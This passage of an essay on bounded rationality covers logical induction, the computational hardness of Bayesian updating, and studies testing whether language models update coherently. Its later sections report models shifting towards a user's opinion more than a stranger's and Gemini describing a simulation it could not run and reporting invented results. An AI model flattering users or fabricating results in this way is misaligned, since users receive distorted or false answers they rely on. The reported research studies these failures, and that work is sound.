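The added freedom also gives a reasoner less guidance. If she conditionalizes, she can work out her new credence from her old ones, as the patient did with her test result. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its prices is "not very transparent". A price may rise because of the combined orders of thousands of programs, none of which contains a reason she could give for her new credence.

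A logical inductor can also recover from unjustified certainty. Conditionalization can't raise a credence from zero, but if the inductor mistakenly prices an unrefuted sentence at $0, traders can buy it and push the price back up.

### What the guarantees leave out

Because a logical inductor can recover from bad prices, one can set all its prices on day 23 to zero and it will still satisfy the criterion. The same is true for any prices on any finite number of days. So if someone has to price a ticket on a digit of π today, the criterion doesn't rule out any price.

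The theorems guarantee that the prices will eventually be as close as one likes to the right values, but they set no deadline, and it could take a very long time. The trader in the table would not make its fifth profit until about day 4.3 billion. Other traders could profit faster, but Garrabrant and colleagues still describe their convergence bounds as poor.

Each day's calculation is also impractical. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another. To check a list, it has to calculate the combined trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the trader's orders. Twenty sentences have about a million assignments, and 100 have about 10³⁰. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner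 with limited computing power can achieve, and no effective estimates of how much computation she will need for a task.

A recent paper on a closely related problem makes the missing rates look more serious. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies credences that are coherent with Peano arithmetic. It shows that a program can approach such credences in the limit, but that no program can provide even a steadily improving lower or upper bound for any of them. Scientists often use statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but sensible scientists check that the method converges reasonably fast. The paper calls credences that a program can reach only in the limit "wholly unsatisfying" without a similar guarantee.

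They don't discuss logical induction, but the objection applies to its limiting prices. A defender could answer that the most interesting theorems concern the price of sentence n on day n, not the limit, but this helps only a little because those theorems don't give a rate of convergence either.

Mercier and colleagues also say that they don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logic. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B can conclude B. A logical inductor partly achieves this. Its prices are computable every day and become consistent with logical relations over time, though no single day's prices have to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved. The answer is very good as an account of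 what good mathematical reasoning looks like in the long run, but much weaker as advice about what to believe now.

### From credences to choices

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that an agent can't just use the inductor's prices to choose the option with the highest expected reward, because it needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. If it never takes some option, it never finds out whether its expectations about that option were right. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent had the same problem.

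They illustrate a related difficulty with a choice between two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and otherwise pays 0. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical truth and always takes the better option. If it takes the first, it knows the second is worth 1, so it should have taken the second. If it takes the second, it knows the second is worth 0, so it should have taken the first. Either choice contradicts the assumption that the agent takes the better option, so no such agent can exist.

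Their own theory describes an agent that faces a long sequence of decisions. For each decision, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, subject to two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards from those tests fall short of the promised ones by a total that grows without limit.

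An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small allowance lets them bid again later, so the agent never stops testing them.

This resolves the difficulty with the offer. The prediction in the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always holds, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only finitely often. Since the agent can't keep overestimating either, it must receive at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the first option almost every time.

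The theory also handles a choice between a payment of 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, it learns to take the 0.6. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could in practice give the odds at which to bet on a particular open conjecture. Their criterion also isn't known to make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are, and they leave open whether a stronger version could.

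## How much computation does conditionalization need, and what can a limited agent do instead?

A logical inductor is slow partly because it has to assign a probability to every sentence of mathematics. But even an agent with a definite prior, a complete list of hypotheses and perfectly certain evidence may be unable to conditionalize, because calculating her new credences from her old ones can take far more arithmetic than she can do.

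### Storing a prior

Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers. An agent who assigns a probability to each combination has to store 1,073,741,823 numbers, and she can work out the remaining one because the probabilities add up to 1.

A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Three yes-or-no parents have eight combinations, so 30 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

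The lecture *Bayesian Networks* uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or an earthquake can set off the alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone if it rings. The network has a table of probabilities for each of these five events, with one number each for the burglar and the earthquake, four for the alarm, and two for each neighbour's call. That makes 10 numbers, instead of the 31 needed to specify the full joint distribution directly. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any combination of the five events occurring or not occurring.

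This saves storage but not always time. If John phones and Mary doesn't, the owner has to add up the probabilities of every combination of the things she doesn't know. This network has only a few combinations, but in a network of 30 yes-or-no variables, with one piece of evidence and one question, the other 28 have about 268 million. Sometimes she can reduce the work by rearranging the sum. If the variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, she can work along it with a few multiplications per link. In a tangled network she may have to keep track of many variables at once, and the network's tree-width roughly measures how many.

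### Why updating can be slow

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so if an algorithm could do it for every network in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think this last claim, called P = NP, is false, but nobody had published a proof that it is false by late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave P ≠ NP a credence of 96%.

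The proof turns logical formulas into Bayesian networks. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses the formula "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃". A fair coin toss decides whether each letter is true, and each "and", "or" and "not" gets its own variable, with a probability table that copies its logical meaning. The last variable is true exactly when the whole formula is. Only one of the eight combinations makes this formula true, so its probability is 1/8. For a formula with 100 letters, the probability might be 0 or it might be 1/2¹⁰⁰. To tell which, the agent has to find out whether any combination makes the formula true, which is an NP-hard problem.

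The agent in this example hasn't received any evidence yet. Her tables already determine her credence in the formula, but she may be unable to calculate that credence, just as she can't calculate a distant digit of π.

An approximate answer would be easy here, since 0 is very close to 1/2¹⁰⁰. But approximation can be hard when there is evidence to condition on. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate every conditional probability to within a fixed error below 1/2. This holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement over always answering 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

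To see how this can happen, add another fair coin and a signal to the network with 100 letters. If the coin lands heads, the signal appears exactly when the formula is true. If it lands tails, the signal appears with probability 1/2²⁰⁰. Suppose the signal appears. If some combination makes the formula true, the signal was at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely on heads, so her credence in heads should be almost 1. If no combination does, her credence should be 0. Even a very rough estimate of the correct credence would therefore show whether such a combination exists.

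Randomization probably doesn't help either, because a fast randomized algorithm would also refute conjectures that complexity theorists believe (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

### When no program can do it

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, prove a stronger result for continuous quantities. They construct two quantities between 0 and 1 whose joint distribution a program can calculate to any accuracy, but no program, however slow, can calculate the distribution of the first given the exact value of the second. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program eventually stops, and which no program can do.

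Roughly, the construction encodes the answers in the digits of the second quantity. A program that stops after a billion steps affects only about the billionth digit. Computing the joint distribution to a limited number of digits therefore requires running each program for only a limited time, whereas conditioning on an exact value uses every digit. Solomonoff's prior has a different problem, which is that no program can calculate the prior itself.

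The theorem rules out a general algorithm for conditioning, but it limits an agent who reads real instruments very little. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that the conditional distribution becomes computable if the measurement includes independent noise with a computable, bounded density. The distribution is also computable for discrete variables, although computing it may take impossibly long.

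### Restrictions that help

The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby apply to algorithms that must work on every network, but many networks are easier. In the table, a rough credence is one that is very probably within a fixed margin of the exact credence.

| What the agent wants | What makes it feasible |
|---|---|
| An exact credence | Small tree-width, and few possible values per variable |
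| A rough credence before any evidence | No restriction |
| A rough credence given evidence | Evidence that was not too improbable |
| A rough credence given evidence | Few pieces of evidence, and no extreme conditional probabilities |

The last row comes from Dagum and Luby (1997), *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Extremeness here depends on how much a variable's parents can change its probability. A positive result on the patient's test is 18 times as likely with the condition as without it. In a table that encodes logical "and", the probabilities are 0 and 1, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty, because a network can't encode a logic puzzle if all its variables are somewhat random.

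Kwisthout also describes small tree-width as necessary for fast exact inference. The 2010 proof of this claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving logic puzzles like the one above takes a number of steps exponential in the number of letters. Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted this conjecture, so the necessity claim needs a new proof. The hardness results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby don't depend on the conjecture.

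### Sampling

An agent who can't add up all the possibilities can simulate some of them. She works through the network from parents to children, choosing each value at random with the probability in its table. In rejection sampling, she discards every simulated case that conflicts with her evidence and estimates the probability from the rest. If the patient simulated 10,000 people like herself, she would keep about 585, and her estimate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct 15.4%.

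In lecture notes, Ruml points out that each simulation is quick, but the method is slow if the evidence is unlikely. If the evidence had a probability of one in a million, the patient would discard about a million cases for each one she kept. Likelihood weighting avoids discarding cases by fixing the evidence and weighting each case by how probable the evidence is in that case. The patient would give a simulated person with the condition a weight of 0.90 and anyone else a weight of 0.05. If one simulated person in 100 has the condition, the estimated probability of the condition is 0.90 / (0.90 + 99 × 0.05), which is again 15.4%.

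But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 simulated people has the condition. Her estimate would then be zero, although her evidence doesn't rule the condition out. If she adopted zero as her credence, no further test could raise it.

Sampling can also make the order of the evidence matter. Suppose an agent represents equal credence in A and B by ten samples, five of each. One report is nine times as likely if A is true, and another is nine times as likely if B is true. Conditionalizing on both gives a credence of 0.5 in A, in either order. To save memory, she weights her samples after each report, draws ten new ones in proportion to the weights, and forgets the report. Statisticians call this a particle filter. After the report favouring A, each new sample is A with probability 0.9, so there is a 35% chance that no B remains. She would then be certain of A, and the second report couldn't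 change her mind. If the reports came in the other order, she would have a 35% chance of becoming certain of B instead. With 100 samples this risk falls to about 1 in 38,000, but she has to do ten times as much computation.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution of some simpler kind, often one that treats all the variables as independent. The agent adjusts her approximation q to make this as small as possible:

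Σ q(z) ln[q(z) / P(z | e)],

where e is her evidence and z runs over the possibilities. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with her approximation in the place that the true distribution had earlier.

She doesn't know P(z | e), but it equals P(z and e) / P(e), and P(e) is the same whatever q she chooses. She can therefore put P(z and e) in the formula instead and find the same q without calculating P(e), which is usually the step that takes the most computation. If q treats the variables as independent, the sum also splits into small sums, roughly one for each table in her network.

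But the agent loses track of how the variables are related. Suppose a light is on when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. An agent outside the room sees a faint glow under the door, which is nine times as likely if the light is on as if it is off.

| Possibility | Exact posterior | Best independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| First up, second down | 0.45 | 0.5625 |
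| First down, second up | 0.45 | 0.0625 |
| Both up | 0.05 | 0.1875 |
| Both down | 0.05 | 0.1875 |
| Credence that the first is up | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The glow is no evidence that the first switch is up, but her credence that it is up rises to 0.75. The formula heavily penalizes her for giving weight to arrangements that the exact posterior makes improbable, so she does better by leaning towards one of the two probable arrangements than by spreading her credence over all four. Leaning towards the other would have been just as good, and which one she ends up with depends on where her search starts.

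She then opens the door and sees that the first switch is down. Her credence that the second is up should be 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. But her approximation treats the switches as independent, so her credence stays at 0.25. If she had seen the switch before the glow, she would have reached 0.90, because once she knows the position of one switch, there is no dependence between them for the approximation to discard. She can avoid this order effect by storing all her evidence and recomputing from her prior each time, but then every update takes longer than the last.

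### Counting the cost of thinking

Lewis's bookie could make money from this agent if he knew how her algorithm worked. Whether she should switch to a better algorithm depends on how much she could lose and how much more computation the better one would need. In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs."

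For example, suppose an agent will win $1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain. Her model of the weather is too complicated to solve, but she can simulate it, and each simulation takes time worth $0.03 to her. Before she runs any, she thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be the model's exact probability of rain. After h rainy results in n simulations, her credence in rain is (h + 1) / (n + 2), by the same formula as for the coin tosses earlier. She then predicts whichever outcome she thinks is more likely.

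| Simulations | Expected winnings | Winnings minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.500 | $0.500 |
| 1 | $0.667 | $0.637 |
| 2 | $0.667 | $0.607 |
| 3 | $0.700 | $0.610 |
| 5 | $0.714 | $0.564 |

She should run one simulation and go with its result. A second alone would not help, because it would either agree with the first or leave her undecided. Running a second, and then a third only if the first two disagreed, would add 3.3 cents to her expected winnings but cost 4 cents on average. Even knowing the exact probability would raise her expected winnings only to $0.75. If the prize were $100, the same extra simulations would add $3.33, and she should run them.

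Her credence after one simulation is either 1/3 or 2/3, when the exact answer might be 0.95. She violates conditionalization on the model she accepts, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

### The cost of deciding how much to think

Working out that table takes longer than running a simulation. The logic student faced the same regress, since deciding how long to think also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian raise this problem for Good's proposal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, noting that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

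Their answer is to evaluate programs instead of individual deliberations. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that maximizes

V(l, M, E),

the expected value of running l on machine M in the environments E. A chess computer has a limited memory, so only finitely many programs fit in it. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, including the clock. By contrast, a program that always works out the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

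In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If she must answer at exactly 8 seconds, she should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest averages only 0.21, because she often has no answer when time runs out. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one averages 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

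This stops the regress for the agent, who just runs her program, but someone still has to spend time finding that program. A designer can use the result of one search for many decisions and can settle for less than the best program. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a single program for all deadlines. It runs programs designed for 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If the ideal program for some deadline takes t seconds, one program in the series has a deadline between t and 2t, and the series up to and including that program takes less than 4t. So on a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well as the ideal one, without knowing the deadline in advance.

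Bounded optimality treats conditionalization as a means to an end. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what she does, so the best program for a small machine might use a crude approximation or have no credences at all. The designer still needs a probability distribution over environments to calculate V, which brings back the problem of where priors come from. An agent can also be bounded-optimal without knowing it, so the standard is more useful as advice to her designer than to her. But some program on her machine can meet it, which is not true of logical omniscience.

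### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea, called resource rationality, to people. They describe the problem a person faces, make assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort those operations take, and derive the best strategy. They then compare this strategy with what people do and revise the assumptions if necessary.

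Anchoring, for example, is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from, and it can result from a sensible decision about effort. Suppose someone starts 50 units from the truth, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. Each unit of error costs her 1 cent, and each adjustment takes effort she values at 5 cents. The first four adjustments save her 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1 cents. The fifth would save only 4.1, so she should stop after the fourth, about 20 units short of the truth.

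Critics object that a theorist can make almost any behaviour optimal, given enough freedom to choose how much effort the reasoning takes. If the person had stopped 5 units short, the theorist could have said that adjustments take little effort, and if she hadn't adjusted at all, that they take a lot. Leike and Hutter's result about AIXI was similar, except that they varied the prior.

The best reply is to estimate the costs from one set of observations and then use the same costs to predict another. If an adjustment costs 5 cents, and each unit of error now costs 4 cents instead of 1, the person should make ten adjustments and stop about 5 units short. If she still stops 20 units short, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, and changing the cost again to fit the result would defeat the purpose of the test.

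The objection is weaker when the agent is a computer, because its designer can measure how long each operation takes. She can't excuse a bad program by inventing a computational limit if another program on the same machine does better in the same time.

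## Do today's language models update as conditionalization requires?

Language models learn to predict text and aren't programmed to conditionalize, so researchers have to test whether their probabilities follow the rule. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models that had to answer immediately usually updated badly. Several recent models came very close to the correct posterior when they could first reason step by step, or run code if the problem was hard. But the same model often gives contradictory probabilities in separate conversations.

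### Finding a model's credences

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask a model for the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes", and tell it to reply with a single decimal number between 0 and 1.

Another method uses token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after a question it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2. Ignoring all other tokens and rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives a credence of 0.75 that the answer is yes.

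Researchers also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, but this can mislead. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Thirty identical answers look like near-certainty, but a nearly certain reasoner shouldn't change her answer so easily unless she thinks the other agents are very reliable.

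A model's stated probabilities may also have little to do with its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker could sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent with the axioms, so testing whether beliefs match actions is separate from testing whether they are coherent. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's stated probabilities as commitments and makes no claim about its inner states. That seems reasonable for a model that advises people, since they will rely on the stated number.

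Coherence and correct updating are also different from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives probability 0.7 happen. A model that answered 0.5 to every yes-or-no question would be coherent, and it would be calibrated if half the answers were yes, but evidence would never change its answers. A model could also update perfectly from a very poor prior and be badly calibrated.

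### Dutch books against chatbots

Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Ten scenarios ask about an event and its opposite, ten ask about a series of six thresholds, and ten ask the same question in two different wordings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers when each question came in a separate chat:

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
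|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

The two election answers add up to 105%, so a bookie could sell the model both tickets at a profit. He could also buy the 70% ticket on Donbass from the model for $0.60 and sell the model the 75% ticket for $0.80. The 70% ticket pays whenever the 75% ticket does, so the model would lose at least $0.20.

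They ran the same tests on Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B. When related questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and test type produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios. The rates fell sharply when the questions were asked in one chat, where the model could see its earlier answers. Gemini then contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma in only one of the 30.

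The figures for separate chats somewhat overstate how inconsistent the models are. They count any discrepancy, however small, and the models chose their answers partly at random, so a model could contradict itself just by answering the same question twice. One pair of questions also isn't equivalent, because a court can block a postal voting rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which is sensible but counts as a contradiction. However, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, which is hard to attribute to randomness or wording.

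The results within one chat are less impressive than they look, because a model that has said 35% can get the probability of the opposite by subtracting from 100%. Its opinion may then depend on which question came first. If Gemini's first answers had stayed the same and it had subtracted to get the second, it would have put the chance of a blockade or quarantine at 35% in one order and 12% in the other.

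### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that these contradictions come from the way language models work. A model produces the answer most likely to follow the question, which may not be its best estimate. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its weight between three sets of probabilities:

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
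| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent. If each question is asked in a separate chat, the answer with the most weight is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is 30%, because two rows give that answer and their combined weight is 0.6. A bookie dealing in $100 tickets can sell the model A for $30 and B for $40, and buy "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same three hypotheses would average them and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

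Goldstein makes the same argument about preferences. A model that divides its weight among several rankings of three options may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, just as a majority of voters can. It might then pay a small amount for each exchange and end up with the option it started with.

Filbry and colleagues' results fit the argument quite well, since Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation. But they don't confirm his explanation. He assumes that an ideal model's token probabilities depend only on what a question means. Two wordings of one question would then have the same most likely answer, so a model that always gave the most likely answer would never give 3% for one wording and 10% for the other. Either random sampling or sensitivity to wording could produce that difference.

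"Never" also seems too strong. The incoherence in the table comes from the rule for turning weights into an answer, and a short program could read the weights and report the average instead. A model that reasons before answering could write out the averaging, and 21% would then be its most likely answer for A. Goldstein replies in effect that training favours models that stay uncertain between answers, because this helps them predict text. That may be true of training on text, but developers can also train a model to report averages. Reasoning has not solved the problem so far, since Gemini and Gemma both reasoned before giving their contradictory answers in separate chats.

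### How far do models move?

In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether models' predictions have the martingale property, which requires the expected change in credence to be zero. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reports violations in three experiments. *From Drift to Coherence* later found violations in ordinary multiple-choice questions too. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drifted early in the sequence.

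*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of updates using token probabilities. In one example, a model assigns probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words after "My favourite author is", before and after it is given a sentence saying that the speaker prefers social observers. The odds of Austen over Shakespeare should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The researchers obtain this ratio by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence after each author's name.

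The correlation between the actual and expected changes, both measured as logarithms, rose with model size in almost every model family. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But a correlation doesn't show whether a model updates enough. A model that always changed its log odds by a tenth of the right amount would still have a correlation of 1.

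Every model updated less than conditionalization requires. For the ten models whose figures the paper lists, log odds changed on average by 0.30 to 0.48 times the expected amount for each unit of evidence. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3. Raising the likelihood to a power of 0.48, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's repair for wrong statistical models, has roughly the same effect.

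It is unclear whether chatbots have the same tendency, because the study covered only models trained to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants. Imran and colleagues also suspect that the sentences they used as evidence caused some of the effect, because the models assigned those sentences much lower probabilities than they assigned to the authors' names.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

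Filbry and colleagues tested more recent models in two games. In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, and after each answer it judges how well every animal on its list fits all the answers so far. The researchers compare the resulting probabilities with those that follow from the model's own judgements about each separate answer. A model can therefore be wrong about animals and still pass if its judgements are consistent. Because the model can't list every animal at the start, it adds animals to its list as the game goes on, which conditionalization doesn't allow.

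In ProteinWorld, the model must identify which of eight fictional proteins it is examining, and can choose among six experiments. It receives a prior and the exact probability distributions behind every result, so only one posterior is correct. In the simple version, a formula gives this posterior.

Five models played both games without step-by-step reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 and two versions of Gemma 4. All updated poorly. As the games went on, the average probability they gave the right answer fell more than 30 percentage points behind that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions and experiments. On 20 Questions, the weaker models ended with almost no success.

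A smaller example with four proteins shows the kind of mistake the better models made. The four start with equal probability, and one measurement practically rules out two of them. The measurement is 29 times as likely for one of the remaining proteins as for the other, so the correct posterior for the favoured protein is 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% when it had to answer at once, as if the measurement favoured that protein by less than two to one. When it could reason first, it calculated each likelihood, applied Bayes' theorem and gave 96.7%.

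The three models that can reason step by step all improved greatly when they did so. In the simple ProteinWorld, their posteriors were nearly exact after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model reached its token limit before finishing. Models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens, which Good would have considered wasted effort.

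The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so the model has to approximate it. In another example with four proteins, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these probabilities after two experiments:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
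| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

With reasoning only, Gemini recognized that the problem had no exact solution and correctly chose to estimate the answer by random sampling. It couldn't run a simulation, but it described one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it relied too much on average values and gave two proteins probability zero. Once it could run code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein and came very close to the right answer. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and made a rough approximation instead of inventing a simulation.

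The only proprietary model Filbry and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Newer models may do better, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which they used to help edit their paper.

They also asked whether a model still needs an outside program to update for it. In 20 Questions, a system called BED-LLM keeps a list of animals outside the model and gives each the same probability. It prompts the model to suggest animals and questions, and to estimate how likely a yes would be for each animal and question. It then calculates which question should provide the most information. They compared this with prompting a reasoning model to carry out the whole procedure. With three recent models, the prompt did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better. But they measured only how often each method identified the animal, so the comparison doesn't show that the models' probabilities were correct.

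### When a Bayesian update does worse

ProteinWorld supplies the correct likelihoods, but real questions rarely come with them. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified.

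Suppose a model treats a symptom as 18 times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it, when it is only twice as likely. If the disease has a prior probability of 1%, conditionalizing on the symptom raises this to 15.4%, when the right answer is 2%. A cautious rule that moved the model to 3% would violate conditionalization but come much closer to the right answer. So a test of consistency can penalize a model for ignoring its own bad likelihoods. The cautious rule doesn't identify which likelihood is wrong, though, and it may do badly on questions where the likelihoods are right.

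### Agreeing with the user

A model that changes its probability when a user expresses an opinion may be flattering the user or treating the opinion as evidence. Atwell and colleagues try to distinguish the two by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to a named third person. They ask how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a particular country.

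Every model in the reported results moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user. For Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, the extra movement would raise a probability of 50% to about 76%. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it would raise 50% only to about 52%. This is good evidence that the source matters, but some of the extra movement may not be flattery, since a user may know more about her own situation than a stranger does.

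They also calculate a Bayesian posterior from each model's own prior and likelihoods. When the models were asked directly and given no outside opinion, the typical error ranged from about 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. This is nearly true by definition, because pushing an estimate further in the same direction moves it away from a target it has passed and usually closer to one it hasn't reached. The calculated posterior also doesn't count the opinion as evidence, so even a sensible response to the opinion can be scored as an error.

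Training on more consistent answers reduced the gap between Llama 3.2 1B's response to a user's opinion and its response to a third person's by about 90%. But the trained model now responded strongly to the third person's opinion, which had hardly affected it before, and its movement towards the user's opinion fell by only a third.

### Training a model to update

Linlu Qiu and colleagues published a method in 2026 that trains a model to imitate a Bayesian program. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examine what the training changes. The task is to recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and after each round she shows which flight she prefers. The Bayesian program updates its credences about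 those preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

One copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B learned from the program's recommendations, which match the user's true choices only 81% of the time even in the last round, and another learned from the true choices. The first copy agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, against 69% for the second and about a third for the original model. This measure favours the first copy, which was trained on those recommendations. The second copy probably also did worse because a true choice may depend on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model that learns from it is rewarded for lucky guesses.

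The copy trained on the program was less uncertain than the program itself. It gave the flight it recommended an average probability of 0.74, while the program gave its own recommendation 0.46.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs inside the models using probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. They recovered an approximation of the program's prior and posterior from both trained copies, but more accurately from the one trained on the program. When they fed the recovered beliefs into an exact calculation of expected value, agreement with the program rose from 84% to 86% for that copy and from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on true choices. The copy trained on true choices therefore seems to contain useful information that it doesn't act on.

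A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity directly, replacing part of it with a pattern associated with a strong preference, such as one about price. They then scored whether the recommendation changed when the program's would have and stayed the same otherwise. The copy trained on the program scored 0.77, and the copy trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. Inserting the first copy's belief patterns into the second raised the second's score to 0.61. The researchers had chosen where to intervene to suit the copy trained on the program, which may exaggerate the difference between the copies.

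Another experiment blocked some of the connections through which information flows between rounds. Agreement with the program fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from each round to the next. Neither restriction fits the model exactly, but its method seems closer to reassessing all the evidence each time, as ur-prior conditionalization requires, than to revising previous credences.

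## How can an artificial agent be designed around these limits?

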